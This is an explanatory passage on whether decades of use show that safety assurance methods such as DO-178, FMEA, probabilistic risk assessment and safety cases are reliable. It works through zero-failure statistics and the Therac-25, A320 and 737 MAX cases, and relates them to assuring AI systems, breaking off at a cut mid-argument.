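# Long field use as evidence that safety assurance methods work, and what it shows for AI

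## What the argument from long use claims

The argument from long use is that engineers have relied on an *assurance method* for decades, so other people can rely on it too. An assurance method is a procedure for deciding whether a product is safe enough to use, such as a software standard or a hazard analysis. The argument can come up wherever someone has to make that decision. Lately it has come up often in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers and governments need ways to judge new systems, and aviation, nuclear power and medicine already have ways to judge aircraft, reactors and pacemakers.

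Higgins makes a popular version of the argument in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an article on what the AI industry could learn from airlines. He writes that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but that a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline was almost zero over the five years before the article.

Specialists tend to make the argument in passing, sometimes with a single adjective. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring "established" techniques from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, reports that writers on domestic safety regulation are optimistic that AI rules can build on "proven frameworks". Calling a framework proven implies that it has worked,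 whereas a technique can become established just by being widely used.

The same gap shows up in the debate over safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend them for the most capable general-purpose models, and point out that nuclear power, aviation and other industries already use them. (They have other reasons too, for instance that writing the argument down helps people find the holes in it.) Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reduce the appeal to other industries to three lines:

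- Fact: safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- Premise: those industries offer techniques that carry over to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: developers should use safety cases to assure frontier AI.

Just before these lines, Feakins and colleagues describe the industries as having used safety cases "successfully", but the fact given in the argument is only that the industries used them. A full version of the argument would need more than three lines, because it has to show that the use was successful and then that the conclusion carries over from the old industries to AI.

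### The five premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The method has been in use for a long time.
2. The products it approved have rarely failed badly.
3. If the method had been unreliable, failures would have appeared and people would have noticed them.
4. The good results are due to the method and not to something else.
5. The new case is like the old ones.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to expect the method to be reliable in the new case. A method's *reliability* is how often a product that passes is as safe as the approval implies. A *false pass* occurs when an unsafe product passes.

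Long use is mostly easy to establish, but anyone claiming it has to specify what has stayed the same over the years. DO-178, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, dates from 1982, but *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) recounts that the 1992 edition was a complete rewrite. A claim of more than forty years' use therefore treats different documents as one. Showing that failure is rare then requires counting how many products passed and how many of those went on to do serious harm.

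The argument from long use makes two claims, that failures would have appeared and that people would have noticed them. Failures appear only if people use the products enough, and in the right circumstances, for a defect to have an effect. People notice only if the failure leaves evidence that points to the product. Investigators look into an airliner crash, but when a hip implant wears out two years early, it may look like bad luck.

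In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper on software standards, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway find what they call the "argument from history" unconvincing. Their first objection is that compliance with a standard and safe operation could go together because of a third factor, such as careful developers, rather than because one causes the other. They add that nobody has measured how closely compliance and safety go together, and that measuring it would be hard because serious accidents are rare and assessors differ in how strictly they apply the same standard. Higgins's own title suggests another possible factor, data and cooperation among airlines.

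The premise that matters most for AI is that the new cases are like the old ones. This is hard to judge without knowing what caused the past success, because you can't tell which differences could stop the method working. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might work better for older systems than for a new one with a more complex processor, more networking or more autonomy. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway considers the evidence of the aviation standard's success quite strong, but warns that it is difficult to predict whether that success will continue without knowing the reasons for it.

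### The survival argument

A shorter version of the argument doesn't use accident statistics. It keeps the premises that the method has been in use for a long time and that the new case is like the old ones. It replaces the premises about how approved products turned out and whether failures would have come to light with one claim, that people would have dropped an unreliable method by now. This is the *survival argument*, the inference that a method still in use after many years is reliable. The premise about cause becomes that the method survived because it was reliable.

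People reason this way about an old restaurant when they assume it would have closed if its food made customers ill. With an assurance method, regulators have to answer for accidents, manufacturers pay for compliance, and insurers pay for the damage, so all of them seem to have a motive to get rid of a method that lets dangerous products through. But for that to happen, the false passes have to cause harm and someone has to trace the harm to the method. The equivalent steps take about a day with a restaurant. The people in charge then have to be willing to give the method up, which usually means having something else to use.

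The survival argument is most useful where there is little direct evidence. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, and say the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. They also report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and that the method is a recognised best practice in the UK. Trusting safety cases on that basis means relying on the judgment of the people who kept using them.

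### Five assurance methods with long histories

DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation software standard, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Software at level A, the most critical, has to meet 71 objectives. For example, its high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, and tests must exercise every statement in the code. Level E has no objectives. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts compliance as one way to show that software is airworthy, though not the only one, according to its guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, take this kind of certification as their model for AI.

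Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a design and works upward. According to the IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the analyst records each item's function, each way it could fail to perform that function, and how each failure would affect the item, the next larger assembly and the whole system. The US military wrote the procedure down in 1949, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* traces it from there to the Apollo programme and the car industry. The US military cancelled its standard for the method in 1998 without replacing it, but engineers still use it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists the method among strategies for systems based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

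Probabilistic risk assessment identifies what can go wrong in a system and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that the first result for a nuclear plant is the core damage frequency, an estimate of how often accidents would damage the reactor core. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two main diagrams. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Suppose a plant's cooling stops only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails on one occasion in 100. If the pumps fail independently, cooling stops on one occasion in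 10,000, but if a single flood can disable both, it could stop far more often. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and argue from the evidence that it is safe.

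Approval by equivalence is common for medical devices in the United States. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates back to a 1976 law, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The regulator therefore examines the similarity between the old case and the new one, which the argument from long use takes as a premise.

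### Safety techniques for AI

AI developers also use *safety techniques*, which are things they do to an AI model, or around it, to make it safer or to check it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures that reduce risk by whether they act on the data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. One well-known technique is preference training, in which people or other models compare a model's answers and further training pushes it toward the preferred ones. Others are safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a problem. Developers can apply a technique for years, but not to the same product. The leading companies replace their models every few months with newly trained ones, called new *model generations*,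 and make smaller updates in between. Wisakanto and colleagues give this as one reason standard failure-rate calculations fall short for AI, because fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model) and new releases keep changing the logic that an assessor is trying to assess.

### What a record is a record of

People who cite a good record often don't say whether it belongs to a product or a method. A *product record* is the history of use and failures of one version of one product. A *method record* is the history of how the products approved by one assurance method turned out. The FAA guidance treats products and methods separately. A developer who wants to install old software in a new system must examine how that software performed in earlier installations, including service difficulties, airworthiness directives (the regulator's orders to fix something) and open problem reports. A developer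 who wants to write new software with an old process must show that the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher. The evidence for this comes from audits, problem reports and past approvals. A method record would be a count of how all the earlier software fared in flight, which the guidance does not require.

It also matters whether a record counts faults or failures. A *fault* is a defect in a design, and a *failure* is an occasion when the product behaves wrongly. If a program miscalculates the date on 29 February, every copy has the fault from the first day, but there may be no failure for up to four years. Service records mostly consist of failures, so a clean record can mean either that the product has no faults or that the conditions that trigger them have not yet occurred.

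Years are a poor measure of use. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may be in place for thirty years and have to act twenty times. A popular chatbot answers more than twenty questions a second, though the model behind it may no longer be in use by the end of the year. The use of an assurance method is measured by the number of approvals, because each time it is used to approve a product, the result can be right or wrong. Software that flies for ten million hours has a long record as a product, but it adds only one approval to the record of the method.

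The last distinction is between safe products and a method that can tell safe products from unsafe ones. An inspector in a factory that makes only good parts could approve every part without looking at it. He would have a perfect record, because no part he approved would fail, but customers would learn nothing from his approval.

Real factories make some bad parts. Suppose a second inspector passes every good part and catches nine out of ten bad ones. In a factory where 990 parts in 1,000 are good, 99% of the parts approved by the man who never looks are good. The careful inspector passes 991 parts, of which 990, or 99.9%, are good. A customer would need a lot of parts to see the difference. If both inspectors moved to a factory where only half the parts are good, the first inspector's figure would fall to 50%. The second would pass 550 parts in 1,000, 500 of them good, so the figure would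 fall only to about 91%.

Several participants at a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised held that the best software teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standards, much as the good factory would go on making good parts without its inspector. Even if they are right, the standards could still be useful. Graydon and Holloway list several ways in which a standard could "work" besides catching faults. It might teach developers good habits, keep incompetent firms out of the business, or give certifiers leverage over a company that wants to cut corners. In the same way, the factory's workers may take more care because they know an inspector is there, even if he never looks at the parts. How much he would help in a different factory depends on whether the workers there know how to make a good part.

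## What failure-free use shows about one product

A product's record is easier to interpret than a method's. It is easiest to interpret when nobody changes the product and its *conditions of use* stay the same, meaning that it meets the same situations as often as before. Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown system has had to act 300 times and has worked every time. Engineers rate a system like this by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. After 300 successes, that probability is likely to be low.

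Some engineers object to the question when the product is software, because a program given the same input does the same thing every time. They call its failures "systematic", as opposed to the random failures of parts that wear out. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that this word is misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault leads to a failure, but an assessor still needs probabilities to reason about when failures will happen, because the inputs are uncertain. The program with the 29 February fault is certain to fail on that date, but a randomly chosen day has only a one in 1,461 chance of being 29 February.

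### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. If one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher p would make it even lower. After 300 uses without failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the shutdown system fails on fewer than one use in 100.

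The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn is about 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses requires 3,000 uses without a failure, and a claim of at most one in 10,000 requires 30,000. At 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements for both confidence levels.

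The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the bound, which also depends on how common good systems were in the first place.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask a more direct question. If a program has run for t0 hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another t? They assume that it fails at some constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Their observer has no prior belief and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible than low ones, and each rate now has a weight of t0 × e^(−λt0). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

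t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in 11. The chance stays at 95% or above for only about the next 53 hours. Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody really thinks all failure rates are equally plausible, but argue that changing how ignorance is represented won't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

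### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation requires more reliability than testing can show. The usual figure for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion without one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli work through a stricter case, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

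No single machine needs to last a billion hours, but a limit of one failure per billion hours matters across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that for 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it amounts to a chance of about 0.1 that the failure happens at least once. This implies about 100 million flying hours for the fleet, or 3,300 per aircraft per year. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and if ten of them only just met the requirement, the fleet could expect about one catastrophe over those 30 years.

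By the same arithmetic, the fleet's record can't show that the system meets the requirement. Even if all 1,000 aircraft reach retirement without a failure of the system, the 3/n rule gives a bound of three failures in 100 million hours. That is 30 times weaker than the requirement, and it is available only once the aircraft are out of service.

### Starting with some confidence

People who trust a new airliner must therefore be relying on something besides its flight hours. In statistical terms, they have a prior belief, and for most priors the record adds very little to it. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours, but who can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must already be 46% confident before the test for it to raise that confidence to 50%.

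Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest a prior belief that makes more of a difference, namely that the software may have no faults that could cause failures of the severity in question (a misspelt menu wouldn't count). They arrive at this idea by asking what certification achieves. Assessors of aircraft software mostly examine requirements, designs and code, and by that stage they don't expect to find any faults. Finding any would make them doubt the whole development process. Rushby and colleagues answer that the examination raises confidence that the faults aren't there. On this view, DO-178C sets far fewer objectives for level D software (26) than for level A because level A calls for more confidence.

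Let P be the probability that the software has no faults, and q the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have them. Software without faults survives n uses for certain. Software with faults survives them with probability (1 − q)^n. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

chance of surviving n uses = P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the chance of survival never falls below P, however long the software is in use. Suppose faulty software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each flight. If the software is certain to have faults, it has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 flights and almost no chance of surviving a million. If it has a 90% chance of having no faults, its chances of survival are 94% and 90%.

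The floor may not satisfy people. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that 90% confidence in the absence of faults could by itself meet the regulatory wording that a catastrophic failure is "not anticipated" during the life of an aircraft type. But passengers would hardly accept this level of confidence if, in the other 10% of cases, the software failed on one flight in 100. The assessor also needs evidence about how often the software could fail if it does have faults, and failure-free use can supply some.

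### Confidence in stages

The difficulty is that nobody knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by *conservative Bayesian inference*, a calculation that takes the few prior beliefs an assessor can defend and reports the worst conclusion compatible with them. Here the assessor defends only P. For software that has survived r uses and has m more to come, the chance of surviving those as well is

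[P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(r+m)] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^r]

The denominator is the chance of getting through the uses so far without failure, and the numerator is the chance of getting through those and the next m uses. The calculation then finds the worst case, which is the value of q that makes the answer lowest. That value is neither very high nor very low, because software that fails almost every time would have failed already, and software that almost never fails is unlikely to fail in the next m uses.

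Rushby and colleagues use this result to explain how a regulator can reasonably approve an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights, when the type may go on to make 100 million or more. (The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by the time they wrote.) At first the regulator needs only enough confidence for, say, six months of service by a small number of aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support the next six months with a larger fleet.

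The table below applies the formula to an invented aircraft type whose fleet grows in this way. The column for no prior belief uses Littlewood and Strigini's t0/(t0 + t), with flights in place of hours. The last two columns give the worst case for an assessor who was initially 50% or 90% confident that the software has no faults.

| Flights so far, no failures | Flights in next stage | Chance of no failure in next stage: no prior belief | 50% belief in no faults | 90% belief in no faults |
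|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 67% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | 75% | 96% |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 87% | 98% |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 67% | 89% | 98% |

In the third row, the worst case for the assessor with 90% belief is a fault that causes a failure on about one flight in 21,000.

Dividing the future into stages doesn't remove the risk. If the same assessor asked after the test flights about all 74,000 later flights together, the worst-case answer would be about 91%, barely above the floor. Stages keep the fleet from flying far beyond what the evidence supports, but this only helps if somebody is ready to ground it when something goes wrong. A single failure proves that the software had a fault, so P drops to zero and the confidence built on it disappears. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic because the normal response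 to such a failure is to withdraw the product and fix it, which creates a new product.

The columns differ entirely because of P, which is based mostly on how people developed and checked the software. An assessor who starts at 90% already trusts the assurance method, so using the high figures in the last column as evidence that the method works would be circular. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that good evidence about the effectiveness of development methods is not widely available. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of fault, or counting how many approved systems have never failed that way. They acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches, and the second would require a record of many products.

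A prior that looks cautious can also mislead. Suppose an assessor assumes that if the software has faults, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This looks cautious because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. But software that bad would fail almost at once, so a short run of successes nearly rules it out, and the assessor's confidence rises much too fast.

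Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, quantify a similar effect. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 successes, and no failures, to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. A more careful assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher). In the worst case compatible with those probabilities, the same claim takes 46,861 successes. The second assessor needs about 42,000 more because they do not rely on the exact shape of a prior that nobody could justify. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior is conservative only relative to a question, because the prior that gives the worst answer to one question may give a mild answer to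 another.

### What "proven in use" requires

Engineering standards turn some of this into rules. They let a developer use an existing component in a safety system on the strength of its past operation, under the label *proven in use*. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. One of its annexes uses the zero-failure arithmetic to work out how much operating experience a claim needs. For functions that run continuously, Ladkin and Littlewood's figures are:

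| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million |

A hundred units running continuously for a year log about 876,000 hours, which is enough for level 1. Reaching level 4 would take them more than 340 years. For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, 95% confidence requires 30 failure-free demands at level 1 and 30,000 at level 4.

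The railway signalling standard EN 50129 is much more lenient about hours. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that the 2003 edition recommends one million hours of operation for levels 3 and 4, with at least two years' experience on different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed records of even minor changes. The standard doesn't explain the figure. By the arithmetic of IEC 61508, a million hours without failure supports a claim at level 1 but is 300 times too short for level 4, so most of the confidence would have to come from the analysis. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments for existing software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the provision as part of a set of supporting requirements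 that also cover the management of changes, and says the developer has to justify the component explicitly.

Schäbe and Braband apply rules like these to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had treated about 50,000 patients without an overdose by the day before the first incident, and they count this as 50,000 hours. Level 1 requires 300,000 hours, so a proven-in-use claim would have failed.

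One of the Therac-25's faults caused a failure only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the failure became more likely the longer a hospital used the machine, even if nobody changed the software. The 3/n rule assumes that future use will be like past use, so a failure-free record from the early months, when operators were slower, would not give a valid bound on the later failure rate.

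### How similar is similar enough?

Engineers disagree about how strictly to enforce that assumption. IEC 61508 requires "sufficiently similar" conditions. Ladkin (2013) objects, in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, with a story about a temperature sensor. The sensor has half a million hours of failure-free use in plants where extreme heat is rare and always leads to a shutdown. The supplier fits new peripheral chips and sells it to a plant that gets that hot for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification covers those temperatures, so an assessor accepts the new use as similar. But in the heat the new chips send several error signals at once, the space for logging them overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks.

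Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The service record contains no such combination, because maintenance doesn't count as service. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will stop doing its job each time, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. They also require that the record include every failure and that nothing outside the recorded inputs affect the software. In one assessment, a developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

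Schäbe and Braband think such conditions are more restrictive than the mathematics requires. Ladkin and Littlewood want software that starts afresh for each use, or can be treated as if it did, so that earlier inputs don't affect later results. Schäbe and Braband rely instead on a theorem about adding up many rare events. If a program has a number of faults that each seldom cause a failure, act independently, and are triggered at random by the surroundings, then the failures as a whole occur at a constant average rate, even if the program remembers earlier inputs. Schäbe and Braband would accept records from similar, representative conditions, as long as somebody logs all failures and operating time. They agree that fixing a bug usually creates a different component.

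The theorem answers the worry about memory well, but it doesn't help with the maintenance mode, because the failure rate may be constant within each set of conditions and still differ between them. On the other hand, Ladkin and Littlewood admit that they can't see how anyone could show that the inputs to something like an operating system will be identical. Taken literally, their condition would rule out almost all field evidence for complex software. A simple worst-case calculation may be more useful than either rule. If one future use in 1,000 will be of a kind that the record doesn't contain, the software might fail on every such use. The record then can't support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, however many hours it covers.

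Both sides want a complete log of failures, and recent work suggests that the log should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that has to decide when to intervene, and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it has run long enough to earn 95% confidence and then fails once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a worst-case calculation gives a finite number of further successes that would restore the 95%. If the log also records the type, a worst-case calculation for an assessor with the same prior beliefs shows that no number of successes is enough, because those beliefs allow that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way.

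### When successes come in clusters

All the formulas so far assume that each use is an independent test, but in large fleets this is often false. If a million copies of the program with the 29 February fault run for an ordinary year, they accumulate 365 million days of use without a failure, and the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below one in 120 million days. But the copies all run on the same 365 dates, which do not include 29 February, and every copy will fail when that date next comes.

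Independence is more plausible for a nuclear protection system, which acts rarely and can reset itself between demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use such a system to examine how much a small doubt about independence matters. Their target of one failure in 10,000 demands comes from the assessment of the Sizewell B power station in England, where it applied to the hardwired backup, while the software-based system had a target of one in 1,000. Their assessors give a 5% probability to the possibility that one result makes a similar result more likely on the next test, and another 5% to the opposite pattern. The second possibility makes no visible difference when there are no failures.

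An assessor who assumes independence grows steadily more confident as the system passes tests. The doubtful assessor's worst-case confidence also rises at first, but then peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. The clean record could mean that the tests are independent and the system is good, or that the results all repeat, perhaps because the tests are all easy or the equipment that checks the answers is broken. If the tests are independent, even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands, ten times better than the target, is very unlikely to pass a million of them. A system that fails on two demands in 10,000 misses the target, but if its results always repeat, it has a 99.98% chance of passing any number of tests. As the passes accumulate, repeated results therefore become more likely relative to independence. The assessor's beliefs allow the results to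 repeat in a bad system, so the worst case is that they do.

Salako and Zhao recommend the calculation as a check and don't conclude that failure-free tests are a bad sign. If 5% doubt barely changes the result, the assessor can keep assuming independence. If it changes the result a lot, someone should examine the tests before running more.

The problem also goes away if the system might have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) repeats the exercise for a protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has none. Further clean tests then can't undermine confidence in the target, because a system without faults is also certain to pass every test. The assessor has to get the 70% by examining the design rather than from the tests. This is feasible for a system that does little more than compare a few readings with their limits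 and shut down the reactor if one is crossed.

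## What aviation's record shows about its software assurance method

For an assurance method, a long record means many projects rather than many hours of use. Suppose a company has used one method on n software projects, and every product has turned out as reliable as it needed to be. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how confident anyone should be about the next project. They treat each project as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success and, as in their calculation for a single program, start with every value equally plausible. After n successes, each value of p has a weight of (n + 1) × p^n, and averaging p over these weights gives the expected chance that the next project succeeds:

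(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Before the first project, the probability that the next product will be reliable enough is one half. After 20 successes it is 21/22, or about 95.5%. Getting to 99% takes 98 successes in a row, and getting to 99.9% takes 998.

With the same weights, the chance that the next m projects all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 20 successes, the chance that another 20 projects all succeed is 21/41, barely better than even. If one of the first 20 products had passed without being good enough, the expected chance of failure on the next project would double, from 1/22 to 2/22.

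People who already trust the method will give higher figures, but their confidence doesn't come from the record. Someone as confident as if they had seen 998 successes would put the figure at 99.9% before the first project and at 99.902% after 20 successful ones. Littlewood and Strigini don't think such strong beliefs are usually justified, because people have often made bold claims for software development methods without much evidence.

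### Why projects are not independent trials

The formula assumes that projects are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Real projects share engineers, tools and code, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 20 projects came from four suppliers, and each supplier's products were either all good enough or all inadequate. The 20 successes would then amount to four trials, and the expected chance that a fifth supplier's products are good enough would be 5/6, or 83%.

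The chance of success also depends on what the company is trying to build. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Both are flight software, and one company might build both with the same tools. An assessor would need to know how much the differences in process, product and underlying problem matter before applying the success rate of one to the other, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for any of them. Engineers who disagree about whether conditions are "sufficiently similar" for a single product can at least compare its inputs and how often they occur, but an assessor comparing two projects has no equivalent data.

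It can even be hard to tell whether a past project succeeded. Software that fails catastrophically once in 10 million hours is 100 times worse than the usual requirement for airliners. But if its fleet flies only a million hours, there is a 90% chance that no such failure happens and the project looks like a success. Some of the n successes may therefore be false passes that nobody has discovered.

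Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and described a missed opportunity. Engineers had built more and more software-based systems but had gathered little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

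### The record at its best

The strongest real-world case for a software assurance method comes from airliners. The standard DO-178B appeared in 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in 2011. Holloway and Graydon describe DO-178C as an update rather than a substantial revision, so it is reasonable to treat the two as one method with more than thirty years of use.

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that over 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. He called this result comforting and surprising. Airlines now make about 40 million flights a year, so the total exposure is very large.

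Software has also prevented crashes. Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that improved ground-proximity warning systems, which would be impossible without software, have largely eliminated these accidents. This also counts in favour of the method, because many more people would have died under a method so strict that it kept these systems off aircraft.

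Using Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires knowing how many pieces of software regulators have approved under DO-178 and how each turned out. No such count is public. The number of approvals may well be higher than 98, because each airliner carries many separately developed systems. But if a new aircraft type had ten new critical systems, even 98 independent successes would give only a 99/109 chance that all ten were good enough, leaving a 9% chance that at least one was not.

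### What "no crash ascribed to software" leaves out

Daniels's claim covers only accidents that destroyed an aircraft, happened in passenger service, and were officially attributed to software failure, and each of these conditions excludes some cases.

Counting only lost aircraft leaves out cases in which the crew saved the aircraft. In 2005, software in a Boeing 777's navigation unit used readings from a failed sensor, and the aircraft suddenly pitched up north-west of Perth, Australia. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. With a less capable pilot, there might have been one crash instead of zero. Rushby lists several incidents involving software, and one event that counts as an accident because it caused serious injuries. The software in these cases had flown far less than a billion hours, so he estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million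 hours, or more often. That is at least 100 times the rate that regulators allow for catastrophic failures. The comparison is a little harsh because none of these failures brought an aircraft down, but a pilot's skill is a poor reason to exclude them when judging the software.

The condition about the official explanation removes more serious cases. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels were firmly on the ground, to keep these braking systems from operating in the air. One side touched down about nine seconds after the other. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned, and two people died. The A320 is older than DO-178B, so regulators had approved this software under earlier rules. Daniels counts this as a case in which the software correctly implemented requirements that proved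 unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. Daniels also reports that most cases in Ladkin's catalogue of computer-related airliner incidents follow the same pattern.

Excluding such cases is legitimate when the claim is that programmers rarely make dangerous mistakes, but misleading when the claim is that airliner software is safe, because a mistake in the requirements endangers passengers as much as one in the code.

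### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most important example came after Daniels and Rushby wrote. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If the reading was still too high after the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

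False sensor readings triggered MCAS soon after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not keep control, and all 346 people on the two aircraft died. The software had done what its requirements specified, but those requirements let one faulty sensor activate it, let it act repeatedly, and relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

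Whether this counts against DO-178 depends on what the standard is supposed to do. Holloway and Graydon explain that it takes the software's requirements from a separate safety process, which also sets the software's level. If those requirements are bad, developers who follow DO-178C may simply implement them correctly. Grazebrook (2025), an Airbus engineer, makes the same point in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, saying that people should consider DO-178C alongside ARP4754B, the standard for developing the system as a whole.

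This is a good defence of DO-178, but it has a price. If the MAX crashes don't count against the standard because the requirements came from somewhere else, then the millions of safe flights don't count entirely in its favour either, because somebody also had to get those requirements right. A person who cites the record has to choose between two claims:

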